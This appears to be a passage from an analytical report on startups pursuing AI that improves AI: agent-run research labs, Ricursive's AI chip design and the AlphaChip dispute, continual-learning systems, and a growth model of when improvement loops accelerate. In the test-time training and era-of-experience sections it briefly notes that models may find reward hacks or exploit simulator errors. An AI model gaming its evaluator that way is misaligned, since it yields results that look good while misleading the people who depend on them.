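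Agents mainly save labour, which Mirendil's $10 million figure does not measure. Suppose a conventional team of 20 would have needed the same three and a half months, with each person paid $1 million a year. Their salaries would come to $5.8 million, compared with about $300,000 for one researcher. The saving would be large even if the computing bill stayed the same.

Agents could also reduce computing costs by finding better recipes, but the public evidence is modest so far. METR judged that the four speedrun records held by AI agents in April were real but not deep improvements, although recent human records looked similar. Ideas that work on tiny models must also work at full scale. Magic tests each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of computation and keeps it only if the trend suggests it will help a large model. Agents could run those tests, but each test would still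 use computing.

Agents are therefore probably the main reason Mirendil's staff is small, and may also explain its speed, but the low computing cost is probably due more to the recipe, the chips and the size of the model than to agents. Mirendil could test this by listing the changes in its recipe, how much computation each one saved, and whether the idea came from a person, an agent or an earlier publication.

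### Discovery Loop's numbers

Discovery Loop has disclosed much less, partly because it is younger. By December 2 it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, or about 40 a day since its launch. Dean says some of this work concerns smaller problems that the company will need to solve later.

The number is hard to interpret because Dean does not define a loop. The two agents in the May speedrun experiment did around 10,000 training runs in two weeks, so 5,000 loops would be unremarkable if each were one short run. The number would be far more impressive if each loop were a research project lasting several days. Dean also does not say how many of the loops produced a change that the company kept.

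To assess the claim, outsiders would need to know how the company defines a loop, what share of proposals it accepted, and how much the accepted changes improved results on tests the agents had not used. Dean writes that the company is "starting to close the loop", which suggests that some of these changes improved the agents themselves.

Discovery Loop has built much of its own infrastructure. Besides the file system and the scheduler for its computing cluster, it has written a version control system, which tracks every change to the code, and a coding harness, the software through which agents and people work on that code together. Most startups would use existing products for these jobs, but those mostly assume that people make the changes, and hundreds of agents editing the same program could easily get in each other's way. Dean says the in-house system gives the company complete control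 over how agents and staff write code changes and over when and where experiments run, and that it can improve itself automatically from the results.

Dean writes that "based on various metrics", the company is at least ten times as productive per person "as what we have seen elsewhere". He does not name the metrics or say what he is comparing the company with.

The significance of a tenfold increase depends on what Discovery Loop measures. In its July estimate of AI's effect on research, METR notes that Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code with its Mythos model. Staff estimated much smaller gains in their own productivity, around fourfold in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and around twofold in METR's own work, and both organizations urged caution about even those figures. If Discovery Loop counted lines of code, a tenfold increase would only slightly exceed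 Anthropic's figure. A tenfold increase in useful research results would be extraordinary, though agents have improved since those estimates.

Several things other than agents could raise the company's output per person. Its staff include three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing, who might be unusually productive anywhere. They are also writing new software, which usually goes faster than changing a large system that millions of people depend on. And if output is measured in experiments, it depends heavily on computing power. A 43-person company with enough chips for a 430-person laboratory could run ten times as many experiments per person without its staff working faster.

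Discovery Loop could make the claim testable by naming its metrics and the organisations in the comparison. A better test would give the same people, with the same computing resources, a set of similar tasks and randomly choose which ones they may do with agents. METR warns that accurate estimates are very difficult to get from this kind of experiment. For example, people may refuse to work without agents or choose different projects when they have them. Even an imperfect comparison would be more informative than unnamed metrics.

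### Selling the tools or using them

Mirendil and Discovery Loop are building similar systems for different purposes. Mirendil wants to sell others the means to do AI research, so that a small team in robotics or materials science can develop its own models. Discovery Loop intends to use its system to solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

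Kleiner Perkins, which has invested in both companies, describes Mirendil as "a frontier lab rebuilt from scratch around AI". But the decisions that Mirendil's researcher kept will pass to its customers. A materials scientist is probably better than Mirendil at choosing a question about materials, but may be unable to tell whether a surprising training result comes from a real improvement or test data that leaked into the training set. Lor will have to help its users make that judgement or attract customers who already have the expertise.

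Discovery Loop has machine learning experts to judge its results while it works on machine learning. When it moves on to other sciences, testing will be harder. An agent can test a training script on a computer within minutes or hours, but somebody has to make a new material before anyone can measure its strength. Running thousands of loops in parallel would then require thousands of physical experiments, or simulations accurate enough to replace them.

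The two businesses may also become more alike than their announcements suggest. Mirendil trains its own models as well as selling tools, and Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies, some of which could become customers. Outsiders will probably be able to judge Mirendil sooner, because Lor's users can report what a project cost and whether the model worked. Discovery Loop can keep its system private until it has a discovery to announce.

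## Ricursive: AI that designs the chips AI runs on

Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop use AI to improve software that runs on chips other companies designed. Ricursive Intelligence wants to use AI to improve the chips too, which means each round of improvement has to wait for new chips to be manufactured. Its founders' earlier system, AlphaChip, helped lay out several generations of Google's AI processors, although chip researchers dispute how much it improved on older methods. Since its launch, Ricursive has released a language model but has not announced a chip of its own.

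### The hardware loop

In Ricursive's plan, an AI model designs a chip that can do more training for the same money or electricity. A factory makes the chips, a developer uses thousands of them to train a better model, and that model designs the next chip.

The founders expect to gain from better chips and from getting them sooner. In a statement quoted by Peddie, co-founder Anna Goldie says that design takes two to three years and that the algorithms have changed by the time the hardware is ready. A team starting a chip today has to guess what calculations AI models will need several years from now, and it would have to guess much less if design took a few weeks.

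At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2026, Goldie predicted that demand for computing would grow at least 10,000-fold within five years, or more than sixfold a year, according to Infobae. She argued that nobody wants to build 10,000 times as many data centres, so chips have to get more out of each data centre and factory. But even chips ten times as efficient would leave the world needing 1,000 times as much hardware, so better design could supply only a small part of the growth she expects.

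### Which stages of design Ricursive wants to automate

Ricursive Intelligence said at its launch that its platform would speed up "every stage" of chip design. *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se, lists fewer stages, all of them after engineers have written and verified the design.

| Stage | What happens | On etn.se's list |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Engineers decide what the chip must do and which processing units and memories it needs | No |
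| Register-transfer level (RTL) code | They describe in code what the circuit does in each clock cycle | No |
| Verification | They test whether the design behaves as intended | No |
| Synthesis | Software translates the code into logic gates | Yes |
| Placement and routing | Engineers and software arrange the components and connect them with wires | Yes |
| Timing and power analysis | Software checks that signals arrive in time and estimates electricity use | Yes |
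| Signoff | Engineers run the last checks before sending the layout to the factory | Yes |

The two accounts are compatible if Ricursive is starting with the narrower list. But the difference matters for the promised speed because verification is the longest stage, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, and a company that automated only the stages after it would not shorten it. The same source reports that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, considers designing a whole graphics chip from a prompt a distant goal.

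Ricursive's investors emphasise the cost of doing all this by hand. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that designing a chip for a 3-nanometre process, among the most advanced in use, costs $600 million to $650 million, and that 50 to 70 percent of this is human labour. On those figures, labour costs $300 million to $455 million per design, so Ricursive could charge a lot for its software and still save a customer money.

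Mistakes in chip design are also expensive. A software company can fix a bug with an update, but as Harvard Edge's *Week 11 Part 1* (2024) explains, chip designers make irrevocable decisions based on incomplete tests. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time may be very useful for writing code and still ruin a chip.

Ricursive will use language models for only some of the work. Azalia Mirhoseini, the other co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that much of chip design consists of enormous arrangement problems that have little to do with language or code, and that Ricursive will build specialised AI for them. AlphaChip was a system of this type.

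### How AlphaChip arranges a block

AlphaChip works on floorplanning, the early part of placement in which engineers position the largest components. It handles one block at a time. Google's engineers divide a TPU, the company's AI processor, into dozens of blocks, each of which can contain millions of components. Most are standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. AlphaChip itself places the macros, which are much larger and mostly hold memory.

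Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described the method in the journal Nature, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. They represent the block as a graph, with components as the nodes and wires as the links between them. A neural network reads the graph and produces a numerical description of each component that reflects what it connects to. AlphaChip then builds a layout:

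1. It lays a grid over the block and takes the macros one at a time, starting with the large ones.
2. For each macro, the network assigns a probability to every grid square where the macro would fit, and AlphaChip chooses a square.
3. Once all the macros are in place, a conventional program positions clusters of standard cells, treating the wires like springs that pull connected parts together.
4. A scoring program rates the finished layout, and AlphaChip adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely.

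This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward. The reward for a layout is

$$R = -(W + \lambda C + \gamma D)$$

where $W$ is the estimated wire length, $C$ is congestion, $D$ is density, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last two count. Congestion is high when too many wires have to cross the same small area. Density is high when components are packed too tightly.

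To estimate the length of a wire, the scoring program draws the smallest rectangle around all the components the wire connects and adds the rectangle's width and height. For components at grid positions (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), the rectangle is 4 wide and 3 high, so the estimate is 7. This takes almost no time to calculate, but the real wire may be longer if it has to take a detour.

The other terms keep AlphaChip from just pushing everything together. Suppose a tighter layout cuts total wire length from 100 to 90 but raises congestion from 20 to 50. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and density stays the same, the penalty rises from 110 to 115, so the looser layout scores better.

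All three terms are quick-to-calculate substitutes for what engineers want, such as low power use and signals that arrive on time. The early version that annoyed Google's chip engineers optimised only the rectangle estimate. Goldie told Sequoia Capital that an engineer on the TPU team then wrote fast formulas for congestion, and that the researchers used commercial software to check that layouts with good scores also did well on the engineers' own measures. Without that check, AlphaChip could have learned to produce layouts that scored well but were unusable.

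Unlike most older placement programs, AlphaChip also carries over what it has learned from one block to the next. The researchers pretrained it on blocks from earlier chips, then trained it for a few more hours on the new block. An older method such as simulated annealing starts from scratch on every block. It makes random changes to a layout, keeps the ones that help and sometimes accepts a harmful one to avoid getting stuck.

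### The Nature results and Google's processors

The Nature paper reported that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. The researchers compared its layouts for five TPU blocks with those produced by Google's engineers and by RePlAce, a leading academic placement program.

The six hours were for arranging one block, and engineers still had to do every other stage in the table. Some later coverage overstated the result. Infobae describes AlphaChip as producing chip designs in hours, and etn.se reports that development time fell from years to hours.

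Google kept using the system. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), it reported that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, with wires 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent shorter, respectively, than those in human experts' layouts. Goldie says Google has since used it in a fourth generation. The chip company MediaTek also adopted it, according to *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (Chahal, Mhatre and Cader, 2026), a post from Lightspeed, which led Ricursive's Series A.

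The growing advantage is weak evidence for the hardware loop, even though it looks like self-improvement. Goldie says AlphaChip got better because it had trained on more blocks. It could have learned the same things on older processors, so the better TPUs may not have contributed to the improvement.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first challenge came from inside Google. *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, by a group that included Satrajit Chatterjee, found that simulated annealing did at least as well as AlphaChip. Google said the paper did not meet its standards for publication and stood by the Nature results. The company also dismissed Chatterjee, as the New York Times reported in 2022.

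Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's method on public chip designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had released only part of the code, so the group rebuilt the missing parts. Simulated annealing, human experts and a commercial tool from Cadence generally produced better layouts than Google's method. The group found that Google's code used starting positions from another company's design software to group the standard cells, which the Nature paper had not made clear. Andrew Kahng, who had written a favourable commentary for Nature when the original paper appeared, retracted it in 2023.

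Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, brought the criticisms together in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He ran no new experiments but compared the two earlier evaluations, concluding that AlphaChip was slower than simulated annealing and commercial software and produced worse layouts. He also argued that the Nature paper left out most of what others would need to reproduce its results. Synopsys sells chip design software that competes with systems like AlphaChip.

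Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They mainly objected that Cheng's group had not pretrained the system, so it could not learn from earlier chips. The group had also used half as many graphics chips as the Nature work, and 26 programs rather than 512 to collect practice layouts. According to the reply, some training runs stopped too early, and the test designs used older manufacturing processes than a modern TPU.

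The objection about pretraining is strong because learning from earlier blocks was the main new idea in the Nature paper. But Google had not released a pretrained model when Cheng's group ran its tests, so the group would have had to train one on whatever designs it could find. And if the method needs a large private collection of blocks to beat simulated annealing, companies without one would benefit much less from it.

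In September 2023, Nature added a note to the AlphaChip paper warning readers that its performance claims were under question. After an investigation and further peer review, the journal left the paper in place and published an addendum a year later with more detail about the method, including pretraining. Google released a pretrained model at about the same time. The founders regard the outcome as a vindication. Nature found no grounds for a retraction, but it did not run a new comparison between AlphaChip and its rivals.

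Neither side has withdrawn its main claim, partly because they tested different things. The critics used public designs to test a version that had not been pretrained, while Google relies mostly on results from private designs. A convincing test would give a pretrained AlphaChip, a well-tuned simulated annealing program and the latest commercial tools the same unseen blocks and the same computing budget. An outside group would then measure the final chips' timing and power instead of using quick substitutes for those measurements. Outsiders cannot do this with Google's TPU blocks because they are trade secrets.

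Google's use of AlphaChip over several generations is still good evidence that its layouts work. The engineers responsible for each block could choose their own layout, and a faulty one would have cost a great deal. But their choices don't show how much of the success came from the learning method and how much came from Google's huge computing resources and years of help from its chip team.

The founders told Sequoia Capital in an interview that the hostility came mainly from people who had developed earlier methods and found it painful to see outsiders do better. That may explain the tone of the argument, but it does not address the replications.

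The dispute also affects Ricursive's prospects, because if pretraining is as important as the founders say, the company needs many realistic chip designs, and Google keeps its own private. Goldie says that customers are willing to share data, but that Ricursive will not train its models on it because each customer's designs should stay private. The company plans to generate synthetic designs instead, but has not published a test of whether a model trained on them does well on real chips.

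### How much faster the loop could run

Even perfect design software would shorten only part of the cycle. If design takes 24 months, and making the chips and installing them in a data centre takes another 12, then using AI to cut design to one month would shorten the whole cycle from 36 months to 13. A 24-fold speedup in design would therefore make the whole cycle only about 2.8 times faster.

With a design time of $D$, a factory and installation time of $F$, and design that becomes $s$ times faster, the speedup of the whole loop is

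$$\frac{D + F}{D/s + F}$$

As $s$ grows, this approaches $1 + D/F$, which is 3 in the example. The table applies the formula to a few other cases, all with illustrative numbers.

| Case | Design | Factory and installation | Full cycle | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | – |
| Design takes one month | 1 month | 12 months | 13 months | 2.8 |
| Design is instant | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months | 3.0 |
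| Verification still takes 10 months, the rest takes 1 | 11 months | 12 months | 23 months | 1.6 |
| Design takes one month and factory time halves | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 5.1 |

At TechCrunch Disrupt, Goldie talked about designing a chip in a week. In this example, cutting design time from a month to a week would raise the speedup only from 2.8 to 2.9. Halving the factory time would help far more, but Ricursive does not run a factory. If training the next model adds three months to every cycle, the speedup from one-month design falls to 2.4.

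A company could start a new design every month while earlier ones are still in the factory, and it would then receive a new chip every month. This would be commercially valuable, but it would not make the recursive part any faster, because the model that designed the second chip would not have trained on the first, which would not exist yet.

Errors would also cause relatively longer delays. If remaking a faulty chip adds six months, a 36-month cycle becomes 17 percent longer and a 13-month cycle 46 percent longer. Ricursive's customers may therefore want to use some of the time they save for extra checks.

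A cycle of 13 months would still fit about nine chip generations into a decade instead of three. But each generation might bring a smaller improvement, because some of the gain between today's generations comes from better manufacturing processes, which would not arrive any sooner. Designing chips faster also would not increase the number of wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) that factories can process.

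While Ricursive waits, it can improve its design software on existing chips, much as Recursive improves training scripts, and test new layouts in simulation. Most of the company's near-term progress will probably come from this software loop.

### What Ricursive has shown since its launch

In its first months, Ricursive had no public benchmarks or products and little to show beyond its founders' record, as CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted in January 2026.

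Its staff also include people who wrote other respected research, at least one of whom had joined by the launch. The company's exhibitor entry for the 2026 Design Automation Conference, DAC's *Ricursive*, credits its staff with AlphaChip and three award-winning papers. One of these papers describes INSTA, a program for very fast timing analysis. The paper won its award in June 2025, before Ricursive launched, and NVIDIA's *Design Automation Research Group* lists it as Nvidia's work. The papers are good evidence of the team's skill but are not results from Ricursive's platform.

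INSTA suggests how the platform might work. A system that tries thousands of layouts needs a quick way to tell which ones meet their timing limits, and Mirhoseini says such fast components would let language models iterate on a design. Other startups are working on the same problem. Partcl, for example, claims its timing analysis is 700 times faster than existing tools.

At TechCrunch Disrupt, the founders said Ricursive optimises the whole chip at once, whereas conventional teams optimise its blocks separately. This could find savings that depend on several blocks, though the number of possible arrangements is far larger. They said the system produces wavy layouts and promised to explain them later. According to Infobae, they announced no new contracts with manufacturers and gave no dates for mass production.

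On November 4, 2026, Ricursive Intelligence released Ripple-65B Preview, a 65-billion-parameter language model that anyone can download and use commercially. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* calls it a general-purpose variant of the model behind its chip design platform. Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. The company says this is the best result for a downloadable American model, just ahead of Reflection's Beam, which scored 80.1 with almost eight times as many parameters. Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) notes that Ripple trails another recent model, Inkling 2 Small, on other benchmarks.

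Ricursive puts the full research and development cost at $32 million, about a tenth of what it has raised, and says the previous best model cost ten times as much. That comparison is rough, because it seems to assume that all of Reflection's reported $150 million a month in computing spending went to Beam during the two months of training. TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) notes that Ripple's score and cost are both the company's own figures and that nobody has independently verified them.

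Ripple shows that a small team can train a capable model, which is half of what the hardware loop requires. The loop also needs Ricursive's models to design better chips, and the announcement contains no chip design results. So far, the company has designed a model to run efficiently on Nvidia's existing chips, which people designed.

The founders told Sequoia Capital around the time of the launch that they hoped to release a first product within a year and offer it broadly to chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek. Later they want to serve companies that have no chip designers of their own. The Ripple announcement, eleven months after the launch, mentions the platform but names no customer for it.

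Competitors have published more about automating the whole process. Verkor, another startup, used an agent to turn a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*. The processor had not been manufactured either, and the computing power Verkor's method needs rises steeply with the complexity of the design. Synopsys and Cadence, which dominate the market for design software, are adding AI to tools that chip companies already use.

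The most informative next result from Ricursive would be a manufactured chip. A customer could have its own engineers and Ricursive's platform each design the same part, have both versions manufactured, and compare their speed, power use and design time. A good result would show that the platform designs better chips. To show that the loop works, Ricursive would then have to train a model on those chips and find that it designs the next chip better.

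## Noeri and Ineffable Intelligence: systems that learn from experience

Most AI models stop learning when their developer finishes training them. A model can answer a million customer questions and still repeat its first mistake, because nothing it does changes its parameters, or weights. Noeri and Ineffable Intelligence both want to build AI that keeps learning. Noeri's would learn from its work inside companies, and Ineffable's from trial and error in simulated worlds.

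The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded Core Automation, also sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces of true AI. But neither Noeri nor Ineffable Intelligence has yet shown that such learning makes a system better at improving AI, as recursive self-improvement requires.

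### What Noeri's system changes

Noeri describes an AI that studies a client's data and workflows, then revises the system around a task. It can change the instructions, the tools and the model that handles each step, and it retrains models where the benefit justifies the cost. The table gives a hypothetical example from an insurer's claims department.

| What changes | Possible change | What a reviewer can check |
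|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Check that the policy was valid before assessing the damage | The new wording |
| Tools | Add a program that converts foreign repair bills | The code and its tests |
| Choice of model | Send simple claims to a cheaper model | Costs and error rates |
| Weights | Train a small model on 5,000 settled claims | Mostly test results |

Choosing a model for each claim could save a lot of money. If an expensive model costs 10 cents per claim and a cheap one costs 1 cent, sending 80 percent of claims to the cheap model reduces the average cost to 2.8 cents. But the system has to learn which claims are simple, because a wrongly paid claim would cost far more than the cheap model saves.

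The system explains each change to the person who has to approve it, which should work well for changes to instructions and tools. A change to the weights is harder to review because it slightly alters millions or billions of numbers. The reviewer has to trust the explanation and the tests, and might approve a model that has improved on ordinary claims but got worse at rare ones.

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton considers this problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-founded the startup Oak Lab with Javed, his former student. Noeri could limit the damage by keeping each old model and switching back to it if the new one fails.

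There is little evidence that the product works. Yejin Choi's claim that a small system beat GPT-5 concerns one research group's tasks, and Inc. Russia points out that Noeri has not presented independent comparisons or results from its deployments. A specialised system might also beat a general model on a narrow task without learning on the job. A better test would compare a system after six months of work with a copy saved at the start, using tasks that neither had seen.

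### Self-distillation: a model as its own teacher

Noeri says its technology comes directly from its founders' research. It names several methods, including self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), from Carlos Guestrin's work. Distillation normally means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In SDPO the same model is both student and teacher, but it is given extra information when it acts as the teacher.

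Suppose a model writes a long program that crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give the whole attempt a score of zero, which doesn't show which line caused the crash. SDPO also uses the error message. The training software gives the model the task and the message, then measures how likely each token of the original program is under the model with that added information. Nearly all the tokens might still be likely, but in one place the model might now favor "n − 1" over "n".

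The software then adjusts the weights so that the model would make similar predictions without seeing the message. In its simplest form, SDPO minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to token $t$, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and moves the student's towards them. If the student gave "n − 1" a probability of 20 percent and the teacher gives it 85 percent, the update raises the student's figure. Where the two already agree, it changes very little.

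According to Noeri, SDPO lets a model solve hard problems "in far fewer attempts", but the company's launch release gives no figure. The gain should depend heavily on how specific the feedback is. An insurer's model would learn much more from "the policy expired on 3 March" than from "claim rejected". The model also has to be good enough to interpret the feedback, or the teacher will perform no better than the student.

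### Test-time training: learning during one problem

The other method is test-time training, which Choi and Guestrin worked on together. It updates a model's weights while the model works on a particular problem. For example, a model looking for a faster GPU kernel could write 500 versions and have a program time them. The training software would then adjust the weights to make the features of the fastest versions more likely, and the updated model would write 500 more. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its model fixed, so it could store what it learned only in its agents' code.

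A search for a discovery needs one excellent answer, so a high average matters less than usual. If the previous record is 90, nine attempts that each score 30 and one that scores 95 produce a discovery, while ten that each score 60 do not, despite their higher average. The training therefore has to favour unusual successes over consistently decent results.

Noeri says the founders' work showed that learning after deployment can give models new capabilities and lead to discoveries. But training repeatedly against one evaluator gives the model many chances to find a reward hack, and a model that improves on one kernel may be no better at the next. If the user discards the updated weights afterwards, they keep the solution but lose the model's new skill.

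Noeri's clients may also have too little data for efficient training. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, notes that models learn new facts inefficiently from small, specialised collections of documents. An insurer's manual might state a rule only once, whereas the web repeats common facts thousands of times. Yang addresses this by generating many varied texts from the collection and training on those.

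Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Both views could be right about the insurer. Synthetic text could help a model learn the current manual, but the model would need new experience to learn that customers had started making a different kind of claim.

### What Ineffable says it is building

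David Silver's plan for Ineffable is much broader. He wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Noeri starts with existing models and a client's data, while Ineffable aims to start without any human data.

Ineffable's investors give a little more detail. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write that the system will have no pretraining and will not imitate people. They expect it to learn everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs by acting "in a world built to teach it". Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* says it will learn by interacting with "engineering environments", which sounds more practical. For instance, an agent could design a circuit in a simulator and test whether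 it works.

Ineffable is hiring people to build these worlds. In November 2026, Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026) listed that role along with one in research and one on the company's platform. NVIDIA and Ineffable are also developing infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning. This training needs different infrastructure from pretraining because the data does not exist beforehand. The agent has to act and the simulator has to respond before the agent can learn from the result.

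Those statements do not specify what the simulated worlds will contain or how Ineffable will measure progress across such different skills. Silver's earlier work on games is the best available guide to the method.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaGo learned partly by studying human games, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) explains. AlphaZero received only the rules. It learned by repeating four steps:

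1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses those estimates to explore promising continuations, then picks a move.
3. The program plays complete games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the training minimises

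$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. For each move $a$, $p_a$ is the network's probability and $\pi_a$ is the probability the move received from the search. Suppose the network gives a move 10 percent, but the search looks further ahead and gives it 60 percent. Training raises the network's estimate, so the next search starts with better judgement and can find still better moves.

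AlphaZero and SDPO therefore learn in a similar way. Both train a network to perform as well on its own as it does with help, which comes from search in AlphaZero and from feedback in SDPO.

Huang and Lin credit AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that also learned without human games, with raising the Elo rating of DeepMind's Go programs from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a player rated 1,300 points below an opponent should win about one game in 1,800. Some of the gain came from AlphaGo Zero's redesigned neural network, but the program showed that superhuman strength was possible without learning from human games.

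### The era-of-experience argument

Silver and Sutton extended this idea far beyond games in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver believes language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. An agent that learns from its own actions can keep producing new data and discover things that no person has written down. According to The Decoder's summary, the essay predicts that AI will come to improve mainly through experience, which will eventually provide far more data than humans can supply.

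The essay's agents would adapt over months or years instead of finishing their training before release. They would also use world models to choose their actions. A robot with a good world model could predict that a plan would knock over a glass and reject the plan without trying it.

The argument for experience is strongest where a system can try things easily and get a reliable result. In Go, a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. A cell or an economy would be much harder to simulate, and an agent could learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Sutton's own view that the world is more complex than any simulator is therefore a problem for Ineffable, unless its agents eventually learn from the real world too.

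Starting without human data would also take a lot of work. A language model's training data already includes proofs, while Ineffable's agent would first have to develop mathematics, or at least enough of it to represent the problem. It might also develop its own way of expressing ideas, which people would have to decipher before they could use its discoveries.

Human data might limit what an agent discovers, but developers can use it as a starting point without relying on it forever. Many language models already combine the two approaches, with reinforcement learning after pretraining on human data. Ineffable therefore has to show that starting without human data gives better results than adding experience to what people already know. The Decoder notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to advance much further.

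### Is learning from experience recursive?

If $\theta_n$ stands for an agent's weights after $n$ rounds of learning from its own experience, then

$$\theta_{n+1} = U(\theta_n, E(\theta_n))$$

where $E(\theta_n)$ is the experience that the agent generates and $U$ is the rule for learning from it. A better Go player generates better games to learn from. But $U$ stays the same, as do the design of the network and the search. AlphaZero got better at teaching itself Go without getting any better at designing learning systems.

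| Part of the programme | What gets better | Is it recursive? |
|---|---|---|
| Noeri's changes for clients | The client's system | Only if they also improve the system that proposes changes |
| SDPO | The model, which is also its own teacher | Partly, but the training rule is fixed |
| Test-time training | The solution to one problem | Only if the solution helps build a better AI researcher |
| Learning in simulated worlds | The agent and the experience it generates | Partly, but skill at a task need not include skill at AI research |

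Yang distinguishes three ways AI depends on people: they supply its specialised knowledge, its training data and its learning algorithms. Noeri's work for clients mostly addresses the first and Ineffable's plan the second. Reducing the third comes closest to recursive self-improvement. Yang's dissertation includes a system that searches for better learning algorithms and can try more configurations than researchers could by hand. To improve itself recursively, the system would also have to use the algorithms it finds to build a better searcher.

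Noeri's best reply is that its method is general. The company says the system that improves a client's workflow can also form hypotheses and run experiments, so Noeri could use it on its own product. It has also chosen varied partners so that its technology "learns to generalize" before specialising. If experience with ten clients taught the system to propose better changes for the eleventh, its ability to make improvements would itself have improved. However, clients own their data and the workflows they develop, which may limit what the system can carry from one client to another.

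Silver could reply that a fixed learning rule does not prevent recursive self-improvement. People have made enormous scientific progress without redesigning how their brains learn, and an agent that became an excellent AI researcher could design a better successor without changing its own learning rule. Huang and Lin already imagine the superlearner designing new computers. This is a good answer in principle, but mastering Go or a simulated circuit would not make an agent an AI researcher. At least some of Ineffable's simulated universes would probably need to let agents build and train other AI systems.

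## When an improvement loop speeds up and when it stalls

An improvement loop can keep producing AI systems that are better at research and still slow down, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. It speeds up only if the system's research ability grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists modeled these two effects in human research decades ago. Their model gives a simple condition for acceleration in AI, although nobody knows its parameters very well.

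### The growth model

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the standard equation to a theory of economic growth from 1995. In the version for AI, the quantity that grows is software efficiency, $A$. If $A$ doubles, a developer can train an equally good model, or run one, with half the computing power. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

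where $\dot{A}$ is how much $A$ rises per unit of time, $R$ is the research effort that goes into raising it, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. It is at most 1 because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as $A$ rises.

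When people do the research, $R$ rises only if a company hires more researchers or buys them better equipment. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort.

If AI does the research, $R$ can rise without any hiring. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R = CA$, where $C$ is the computing power that the company gives them. Putting this into the equation gives

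$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate now rises with $A$ if $\lambda > \beta$ and falls with $A$ if $\lambda < \beta$.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6. Each time $A$ doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which by itself would speed up growth by 52 percent ($2^{0.6}$ is about 1.52). If $\beta$ is 0.5, harder problems reduce that faster rate by 29 percent, so growth ends up about 7 percent faster than before and the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If $\beta$ is 0.8, harder problems reduce it by 43 percent, so growth ends up 13 percent slower than before and the next doubling takes about 15 percent longer.

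In both cases in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months. The table also includes the borderline case, where the two exponents are equal. These values are illustrative.

| $\beta$, with $\lambda$ = 0.6 | 1st doubling | 2nd | 6th | 11th | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
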